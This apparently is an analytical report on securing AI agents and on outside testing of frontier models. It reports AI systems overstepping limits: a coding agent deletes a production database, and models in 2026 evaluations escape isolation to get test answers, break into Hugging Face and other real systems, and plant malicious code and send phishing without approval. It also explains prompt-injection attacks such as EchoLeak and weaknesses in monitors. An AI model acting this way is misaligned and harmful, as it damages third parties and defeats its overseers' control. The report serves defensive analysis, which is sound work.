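Activity monitoring requires the most context. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time, because checks on single actions can miss their combined effect. At the Black Hat conference that August, Ben Hanson of Zenity, which sells security for agents, described a coding tool running on Claude that had deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. He said the controls had confirmed that the tool was allowed to delete things,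 but not that anyone wanted it to. To stop the deletion, a monitor would have needed access to the original request and the ability to intervene without waiting for a person.

These limits can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. *CT0* (2026) reports that in a small AgentDojo test, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64. It also cut the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 out of 32, which many companies would find unacceptable. Plain access rules may interfere less with legitimate work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), putting an access-control list between a GPT agent and its tools lowered task completion by about 13 percentage points when there was no attack. The drop was only 3 of 24 tasks, so it could be due to chance.

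Another drawback is the frequent approval requests, which Anthropic says users learn to ignore. Information-flow control can reduce the number of requests. The system labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before the agent acts, so it needs to ask a person only when an action would break a rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with this control needed fewer approvals and completed the same number of tasks.

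### Designs that separate planning from reading

A more thorough approach is to decide what the assistant will do before it reads anything from a stranger. In one version, the dual-model pattern, the first model gets only the employee's request and writes a plan. The second model reads the emails but can't use any tools, and it returns values that fill blanks in the plan.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to reply to a client's latest email with the date of their next meeting. The first model writes a short program that finds the email, uses the second model to identify which meeting the client means, looks it up in the calendar and sends the client the date. The email might also contain an instruction to forward ten messages to a stranger. The second model may well be fooled, but the program has no step for forwarding messages, so they aren't sent. According to *Design Patterns for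 Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), this design makes an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' text should rarely determine which actions it takes.

The pattern doesn't protect the contents of the reply. The same work warns that an attacker could make a draft include confidential information or a new planted instruction for colleagues. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the second model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan then sends that reply as intended.

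CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, addresses this with a special interpreter that runs the program one step at a time and tags each value with its source. If the reply contains text from the private notes, it carries their tag, and a rule can stop it from going to an outsider. The tags also have to reflect choices the program makes based on the notes, because a message can leak what the notes contain without including any of their text. If the program sends one message when the answer in the notes is yes and another when it is no, the recipient can work out the answer from which message arrives.

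A company can build this without the model's developer, because the design changes only the software around the model. But it can't handle every request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which applies the same idea to websites, rules out requests such as reading incoming email and completing every action item. That would let strangers' emails set the assistant's tasks, which a fixed plan is meant to prevent.

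Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion depend on who built the version tested. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. It also says that CaMeL was much more secure there than simpler defences. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, another privilege control, on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither control reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it, while the CaMeL-style control reduced it less. The only added defence that clearly helped in that experiment was one that worked on the model itself.

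The researchers had adapted both controls to agents that run commands on a computer, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. The original CaMeL may do much better. But a company that wanted CaMeL for its own agent would also have to adapt it, so the result is a fair warning that adaptation can weaken or remove the protection.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Christodorescu, Fernandes, Jha and colleagues (2026) make the general case for these controls in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, the AI security company Gray Swan and several American universities. They note that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image-recognition models, and have done the same with language models without much more effort. Operating systems deal with untrusted programs by limiting what each one can do, and the paper proposes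 treating the model in an agent the same way.

In one design, a reference monitor sits outside the model and permits or refuses every action according to a written policy. The security argument does not depend on how the model behaves, so it should hold for any model and any cause of a bad action, including an honest mistake. Better training still helps because it leaves fewer bad actions for the monitor to stop, but security must not depend on training alone.

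Christodorescu and colleagues support their position with eleven real attacks on agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. They conclude that in every case, information flowed somewhere it should not have. Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its makers had mistakenly exempted one such command. The diagnosis is convincing, but it was made in hindsight, and nobody rebuilt the products to confirm that the principles would have prevented the attacks without severely limiting what the products could do.

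Some problems remain unsolved. One is turning an instruction like "don't share sensitive data" into a rule that software can enforce, since what counts as sensitive depends on the context. Another is tracking data through a model. If the assistant reads a payroll file and a stranger's email together, the only safe assumption is that its answer contains information from both. After a few steps, every answer is labeled as containing data from every source, so the labels no longer help.

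One objection is that a capable agent will find a way out of whatever confines it, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the confinement was faulty, because the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages that could make outside requests on their behalf. The diagnosis is reasonable, but it would also fit almost any escape, because investigators can usually find some gap afterwards. If OpenAI left such a gap, a company with two hundred staff could easily leave one too.

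The paper proposes moving security out of the developer's model and into a monitor that is independent of it, but doesn't specify which company should build the monitor. Either a specialist firm or the model's developer could do so. Anthropic, for example, supplies both the model and the permission rules in Claude Code. Under the paper's scheme, the policy comes from an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer. For the email assistant, that mostly means the deployer.

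Two of the paper's principles are also arguments against many security products. The first, which Christodorescu and colleagues share with Saltzer and Schroeder, is to keep the trusted parts small. The second is that a language model makes a poor monitor, because it is unpredictable and attackers can fool it too. A guardrail that uses one model to judge another's actions can be a useful extra, but it isn't the fixed check the paper recommends. The argument therefore supports good design by the deployer more than it supports specialists, although a specialist could sell the deployer a gateway or a sandbox.

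### One layer for several models

A better argument for specialists, made by Liu Yan and Snyk, is that customers use models from several developers. A company might use one developer's model for email, another's for writing code and an open-weight model for confidential files. Each comes with different protections and settings. A company that relies on those has to learn three systems and can't easily apply one rule to all of them, such as keeping client data inside the company. With a gateway in front of all three models, the company can set the rule once and keep the records in one place.

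The common layer also stays the same when a model changes, so a fixed rule about where mail can go works as it did before the update. Brian Blakley, the security chief of Bellini Capital, says in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* that a supplier can update a model without changing its version number. His team uses a set of test cases to compare the model's new answers with earlier ones, and it locks the version where the supplier allows that. He can't point to an incident caused by a silent update, though he adds that his team may not have been measuring the right thing.

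This is a strong argument for common rules on actions but a weaker one for common filters. Liu's results suggest that a filter suited to one agent's data may do badly on another's, so a company that installs one filter everywhere shouldn't expect it to protect every agent equally well. The company could also build the common layer without a specialist, by writing its own gateway or using one from its cloud provider.

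A common layer also has drawbacks. An outside product has no access to a closed model's internal signals, and it adds delay. Waibl and colleagues compare a hypothetical filter that takes three seconds with one that takes a tenth of a second. For an agent that makes 20 tool calls in sequence, the slower filter adds a minute and the faster one adds two seconds. The most serious drawback is that a gateway to every model usually holds the passwords for all of them.

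### The poisoned scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway library that lets a company's software use many developers' models through one interface. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports about 3.4 million downloads a day. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM. The group got in through Trivy, a free security tool made by the specialist firm Aqua Security to check software for known weaknesses.

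In late February, an automated attacker stole an access token from the Trivy project. According to a report quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, Aqua repaired the visible damage but didn't remove all of the intruders' access. *TeamPCP Part II* (pipebreach, 2026) reports that TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March.

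JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains how the attack spread to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's build system automatically downloaded the latest Trivy to scan each new version. The poisoned scanner ran inside that system and stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March TeamPCP used them to release two malicious versions, which collected passwords and keys from any computer that ran them.

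Coopersmith's notice that day, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), directed other developers to the reports on LiteLLM's project page. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, confirmed the compromise and traced it to Trivy, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. PyPI, the public library that distributes LiteLLM, blocked the two compromised versions about three hours after the first appeared. At the download rate Snyk gives, people would have downloaded LiteLLM more than 400,000 times in those three hours, though not all of them would have received a compromised version, because many users stay on an older one.

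JFrog and Snyk both sell protection against this kind of attack, but their accounts agree with each other and with the maintainer's. The case shows that an extra security product can add risk. LiteLLM's maintainers followed security advice by checking their software with an outside specialist's tool, and the attackers got in through that tool. LiteLLM was also a valuable target because it connects to so many models. Pipebreach calls it a vault of AI credentials, since one compromised gateway can expose a company's keys to every model developer it uses.

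Companies can still reasonably use scanners and gateways. Like the CrowdStrike outage, the case is mainly a reason to give security products fewer privileges and to update them carefully. If the maintainers had kept using a Trivy version they had already checked, the new release would not have reached them. They could also have run the scanner where it couldn't read the publishing credentials. Both precautions take little effort once someone has thought of them.

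### Do ordinary deployers have the skill?

Most of the better defences in this section require a deployer that can design permissions, run a sandbox and understand its own logs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, gives some reason to doubt that many deployers can do all this. IBM sells both AI and security services. The paper describes two authorised attacks on commercial agent products in 2025. The teams behind the products had stricter coding standards and more formal reviews than a typical open-source project.

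The first product was an assistant that helps programmers find and repair faults in their code. An outsider with no special access could plant instructions in a fault report and, when the owner asked the assistant to look at it, take control of the machine where the assistant ran. From there the testers could reach copies of other customers' code. The team had relied on three protections:

- It assumed that an owner who asked for help had consented to whatever the assistant did, although the owner couldn't see the planted instructions.
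- It allowed only a list of approved commands, but some of those could be used to run others.
- It trusted the monitoring on its existing cloud system, which raised no alarm because the assistant's actions came from inside the company.

The second product let users build their own agents. It ran users' code with few restrictions, on the assumption that they would add protections before relying on the agents. The testers also found data left over from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one user's files to another. Better model training would have made little difference, because users could run code through a testing feature that bypassed the model.

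The two products IBM's own team tested are not a representative sample, and the tests date from 2025. But the mistakes were basic, and they came from teams that build agents for a living. A company whose main business is something else would probably do no better with an equally powerful agent. It can make security much easier by choosing a weaker one. An assistant that drafts email but can't run code or send anything needs far less protection than either product.

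Eykholt and colleagues conclude that securing agents now takes more expertise than typical developers and users have, and that telling people to build securely is no longer enough. They want ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that a programmer can switch on with a simple command. Supplying these protections is probably the best opportunity for specialist firms, although a cloud company or a model developer could supply them too.

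Ready-made tools still need the right settings. Eykholt and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant with many built-in protections, and found its permission rules spread over several levels, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. A user can write a valid policy that permits something they never intended, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it has no information about the user's intent. An outside firm would also need somebody at the company to explain what the policy is meant to allow.

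## Do outside testers find what developers miss?

IBM's testers found basic mistakes in two commercial agent products, even though the makers held formal security reviews. Results like that support premise 2 of the separation-of-duties argument, that people who neither built a system nor answer to its builders catch flaws the builders leave in. But outside testers can still answer to the builders if the builders choose and pay them.

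The best field experiment on that difference concerns factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this market with the regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The rules were strict on paper, since an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could serve the same factory for at most three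 years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks.
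- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings had matched the backchecks closely.

Towards the end, the colleges also took surprise readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all the pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limits, and the auditors' reports put the figure 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut that excess by 23.4 points:

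28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4

Roughly four in five of the false passes disappeared. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts. An honest report had consequences for them because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest factories.

The auditors in the experiment were outsiders under both the old system and the new one, but working for a separate company had done little by itself to make them honest. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each. The same people were much more honest when the factory did not choose and pay them.

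The experiment can't show whether outsiders do better than a company's own inspectors, because no factory in it inspected itself. It also can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, for example, a factory could bribe a centrally paid auditor fairly safely. Copying only the central fund may therefore bring a much smaller improvement.

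The Gujarat pollution audits are good evidence about conflicts of interest, but they provide very little evidence about AI testers' shared assumptions or skill. An auditor who reports a different number from the meter's reading has lied or never looked, whereas a tester who attacks an email assistant for a fortnight and finds nothing may have honestly missed the attack that works. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, which would expose a tester who skipped the work or softened the results. But copying a tester's attacks would not show that they were unimaginative.

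Duflo and colleagues also mention two studies of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One compared an agency paid by borrowers with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged certain complex debts more accurately than the team closer to sales. Both results support having the deployer pay for a test, or keeping a developer's own testers separate from the people who sell the product.

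### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, does much the same job as the email assistant in the earlier examples. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal a company's data through Copilot by sending one email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions hidden in it, collected confidential material and concealed where the instructions had come from. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

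Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, then reported the flaw to Microsoft, the only company that could repair the product. Microsoft tried a fix in April, but in May it found further problems around the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that five months was very long for this sort of repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

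Customers could do very little about the flaw. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that it scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, with no action needed from customers. They presumably didn't know about it until June, because Aim held back its research until the fix was complete. By Microsoft's own assessment, no customer was harmed.

EchoLeak fits premise 2 well. Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points and failed, so the company had neither ignored the danger nor lacked security staff. Aim was also largely independent. It chose the target itself because it wanted to develop guardrails against such flaws, which it could sell to its own clients. Selling guardrails also gave Aim a reason to make the flaw sound frightening, and Gruss said that a company boss adopting agents should be "terrified".

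But we can't infer from one success how often outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Aim, a start-up, had good reason to publicise the flaw it found, while flaws that Microsoft's own testers catch before release don't make the news. The repair also needed both companies, because Aim found the original flaw and Microsoft found the problems that its first fix had left.

### Who ran the tests that went wrong in 2026

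Developers want to know how good a new model is at hacking before they release it. In the usual test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers often switch off some of the normal safeguards to measure what the model can do. Safety then depends largely on keeping the exercise isolated from the real internet. That isolation failed several times in 2026, in exercises that were managed in several different ways.

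In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during what OpenAI (2026) calls an internal evaluation. OpenAI says the models escaped an isolated environment to obtain the test's answers. According to the same post, OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected the attack and begun containing it when the two companies made contact. At that point, OpenAI had not yet worked out what its models had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's conference talk and reports that OpenAI discovered its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

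Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop reports that this behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach.

The other commercial cases involve Irregular, a specialist firm from Tel Aviv that tests unreleased models for the large developers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45 and its funding at about $80 million. Irregular had populated its test environment with fictional companies. The environment should have had no internet connection, but somebody had configured it wrongly, and models from four developers got out and entered real systems:

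- An OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target's, according to OpenAI's post, which Willison (2026) quotes.
- Meta said one of its models had compromised an outside system, and that it had learned this from Irregular.
- Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, quotes Google as saying that the model stopped in all three cases.
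- Three Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest of them in April.

Press accounts differ on who ran the tests in Anthropic's cases. The Indian Express says Irregular conducted them, while Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them as Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it had no internet access. Irregular supplied the environment and, in at least one case, chose the fictional target. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" for the open internet connection. It seems fairest to call these joint tests in which each partner assumed that the other had blocked internet access.

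The consequences were real, although smaller than at Hugging Face. One Anthropic model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's records, and carried on after identifying the company as real. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used what it stole there to get further into that company's infrastructure. The newest of the three models broke into one organisation, then stopped by itself when it identified the target as real.

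The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had trouble with an evaluation, in which it deliberately gave models internet access. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used the access to invent online personas, plant malicious code in a real software project and send phishing emails to real developers. AISI had not approved these actions.

| Model and date | Who ran the test | How the model got online | Who discovered the incident |
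|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | It escaped isolation | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately |
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Connection left open | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, disclosed in August | Irregular | Connection left open | Irregular, by its own account |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Irregular | Connection left open | Irregular |
| Google, May | Irregular | Connection left open | Irregular |
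| Anthropic's Mythos 5, disclosed in August | AISI | AISI allowed it | AISI reported it |

Antena 3 also attributes the Hugging Face breach to Irregular's testing. That appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI describes an internal test and The Record treats the breach as separate from Irregular's testing.

### An outsider can leave the door open too

Snyk wrote about Hugging Face two days before Anthropic disclosed its incidents. It concluded that self-validation had failed because of how OpenAI arranged the test, and that independent validation would have caught the problem before Hugging Face had to. The second claim is hard to accept because an independent specialist was involved in all of the Irregular cases, and the earliest still went unnoticed for about three months.

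Irregular told Semafor in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that its incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is true but a weak defence, because OpenAI's models had to find a previously unknown flaw to escape, while Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have done more to check every connection beforehand and watch the logs during the tests, both of which would have helped to expose the problem.

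Snyk could correctly reply that Irregular was not independent in the right way. Irregular had built the test environment, so it was a poor judge of whether that environment was sealed, and the developers whose models it tested were also its clients. But Snyk would then be conceding that outside firms need checking just as developers do.

The published figures don't show whether in-house or outside tests fail more often. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't say how many took place at Irregular. A fair comparison would need the same figure for OpenAI's in-house tests and for Irregular's other clients. The incidents also concern running a test safely, which is a different skill from finding flaws, so Irregular could be careless about its network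 and still be excellent at measuring what a model can do.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later. It found all three incidents by the following day and told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports Irregular's statement that it told four developers in late July. But Anthropic seems to have warned Irregular, rather than the reverse. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays CNBC's reporting, Irregular acknowledged that Anthropic raised the issue first.

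A developer caught a mistake in a specialist's environment, and the specialist then alerted other developers to break-ins by their own models. Each found what the other had missed once OpenAI's decision to publish gave it a reason to look. That decision probably did more good here than any tester's independence.

The cases also show how few testers there are. One firm's mistake affected four of the largest developers, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update affected millions of computers. Sundeep Bhimireddy of the start-up Von told CNBC that only a handful of organisations can do this work at the highest level, and besides Irregular he named the non-profit METR and Apollo Research. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing to work with Irregular. That may be sensible, since a firm that has just had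 this failure will presumably check its connections, but the two developers may also have few alternatives.

### What outside testers lack

Aim needed three months to understand Copilot because it had to study the product from outside. Testers can work faster if the developer shows them more. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. A tester may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer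 has left out its bad results.

Outside testers also have limited time. The Indian Express reports that Irregular's tests last days or weeks, depending on the model. Criminals can attack the finished product for as long as they like.

Developers also have a lot of influence over what the public hears. Brundage and colleagues say that developers grant deeper access through individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For example, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That week was a natural choice because many of the key events happened then, but it left out the preceding weeks, when OpenAI had missed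 the warning signs. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the missed signs in its own report, but it did not ask the outside groups to check that part of the account.

Irregular's silence did more harm to its reputation. Its statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, said that "a few interactions" had led to real attacks. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the statement didn't give the number of incidents, and that the firm had earlier declined to say whether there had been any beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced. Google's cases became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. If Irregular told Google in late July, as it says, it knew about a fourth developer's cases when it published a statement that didn't say whether there were other incidents.

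Confidentiality agreements may explain this, and a client would not normally want its tester to announce the client's failures. Google said it had seen no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies were told. Still, a tester that can't speak without its client's permission is of limited use to anyone else. A company deciding whether to put Gemini in charge of its email would have learned nothing from Irregular.

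### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, in which outside experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use and how it makes safety decisions. That scope is important because the models that entered Hugging Face in July were in an internal test, which an audit limited to released products would not have covered.

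The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier developers generally. It recommends that the most advanced developers soon reach level 2, where auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now, even in a good audit, auditors have to take some of what the developer says on trust.

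Several of the paper's other proposals resemble the Gujarat reforms. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors, roughly as the engineering colleges did. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. The Gujarat researchers changed how auditors were paid, whereas the paper more cautiously recommends urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. Its many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits or benefit from them.

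An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review. This is better than an annual certificate for a product that changes every few months, but it requires continual work from auditors, who are already scarce.

None of this tests how the deployer has set up the system. A level 2 audit of the developer might reassure a 200-person company about the model, but it wouldn't reveal that the company had given its email assistant access to the payroll folder.

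### Letting outsiders in safely

Developers have good reason to limit access. Thieves could steal a model's weights from a tester who holds them, and a small firm is probably easier to steal from than a large developer. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, say this leaves both sides stuck, with developers restricting access for security and evaluators lacking the information they need.

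The framework comes from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. For each of six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals and the machines it runs on, it rates the severity of seven risks, such as model theft and stolen credentials. It then suggests protections, such as making access expire after a fixed time or limiting it to the data a test needs, and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Agreed ratings would make it harder for a developer to refuse all access by pointing to the dangers of the deepest access.

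Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. Contributors included Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief. The report appeared in May 2026, the same month Gemini got out of Irregular's environment. Most of the seven risks it lists concern damage to the developer's model or secrets. It mentions weaponisation as a possible outcome, but none of the seven is specifically the risk that a model under test will attack strangers from the tester's own machines, which a revised version should probably add.

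### Evaluators inside the company

Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the developer, where they could watch models during development. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

Embedding evaluators at developers should help with access and time. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May might have seen the behaviour that led to the breach two months later, and would not have needed OpenAI to choose which week to examine. It is less certain that anyone would have listened, since OpenAI's own staff had access to some of the same signs.

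It does less for independence, and could weaken it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, as evaluators who work alongside the engineers every day would be. In their own study, though, the same auditors reported much more honestly once the client no longer controlled their pay and somebody checked their readings. The value of the September pledges therefore depends on the terms of each arrangement, above all on who pays the evaluators, who can remove them and whether they can publish bad news without permission.

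The work that followed the summer's incidents gives some idea of what the companies will accept. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish at length, within dates it chose. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include every transcript and some access to the models, which is more than OpenAI offered. About a month later, it still described that review as planned. Both companies also tightened their own testing. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls on its infrastructure. Anthropic promised to monitor its test records continuously and check its vendors more closely, so the developer will also be checking the outside tester the next time a firm like Irregular runs a test.

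## What changes when AI developers sell security?

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose tools let companies attack AI models and compare how well they held up. Customers had used those tools on models from several developers, so OpenAI was buying a way to test its competitors' models as well as its own. The purchase looks like a clear mistake under the separation-of-duties argument. That argument applies less directly to most of the security products developers have started to sell, which are of a different kind.

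### What the developers launched and bought

Anthropic and OpenAI built up security businesses during 2026. The last column of the table shows whether each move aimed to protect AI systems or to use AI to protect other software.

| Month | Developer | Move | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Claude Code Security, which looks for flaws in code | Using AI to secure software |
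| March | OpenAI | Codex Security, which finds flaws and proposes patches | Using AI to secure software |
| March | OpenAI | Agreement to buy Promptfoo | Securing AI systems |
| April | Anthropic | Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos models to find flaws | Using AI to secure software |
| May | OpenAI | Daybreak, a wider cyber-defence programme | Mostly using AI to secure software |
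| October | Anthropic | Cyber Mission, with free scans for open-source projects and help for power and water systems | Using AI to secure software |
| October | Anthropic | Agreement to buy Opaque Systems | Securing AI systems |
| October | OpenAI | Reported talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security consultancy | Both |

Only the Promptfoo and Opaque purchases are mainly about protecting AI systems. Codex Security could find a mistake in the wrapper around the email assistant, but it wouldn't stop prompt injection. Most of these products therefore compete with firms that check software rather than firms that sell guardrails.

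*Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps it protected. It makes sense for developers to be responsible for this protection, because customers of a hosted model can't add it themselves. But someone other than Anthropic should be able to check that it works.

### Finding flaws is the easy part

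The developers' tools find many flaws. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were critical or high severity. The figures come from 33 reports by some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true totals are higher.

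These discoveries have had less effect on security than you might expect from the numbers. When Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

In one OpenAI scheme, finding flaws has outpaced fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the scheme, run with Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's models look for flaws in open-source software and human experts review the results. The volunteers and staff who maintain each project then decide whether to accept a patch. On 25 October the scheme's dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Engineers had written patches for 679 of the findings, about a third, and maintainers had accepted 466 of those patches.

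Patches can also cause new problems. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that maintainers had accepted and found 21 regressions, in which a change broke or slowed something that had worked before. The firm said none of them removed a security protection, but its own engineers take part in the process it was assessing.

AI has made it easy to find possible flaws, but confirming and repairing them still takes skilled people. That would explain why OpenAI might want to own a consultancy that employs many of them.

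### The Trail of Bits talks

In mid-October, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to acquire Trail of Bits, citing people familiar with the matter. Both companies declined to confirm the talks publicly, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *消息称 OpenAI 洽谈收购开源安全厂商 Trail of Bits，为应对 AI 风险铺路*. wallstreet:online's *OpenAI schlägt zurück* (2026) noted that the talks could still end without an agreement.

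The outcome of the talks is unclear. Exame still described OpenAI and Trail of Bits as partners on 25 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for November doesn't list a sale of Trail of Bits, though it includes deals much less prominent than this one would be. OpenAI therefore probably hadn't announced a purchase by the end of that month, but the talks may have continued or collapsed without any public statement.

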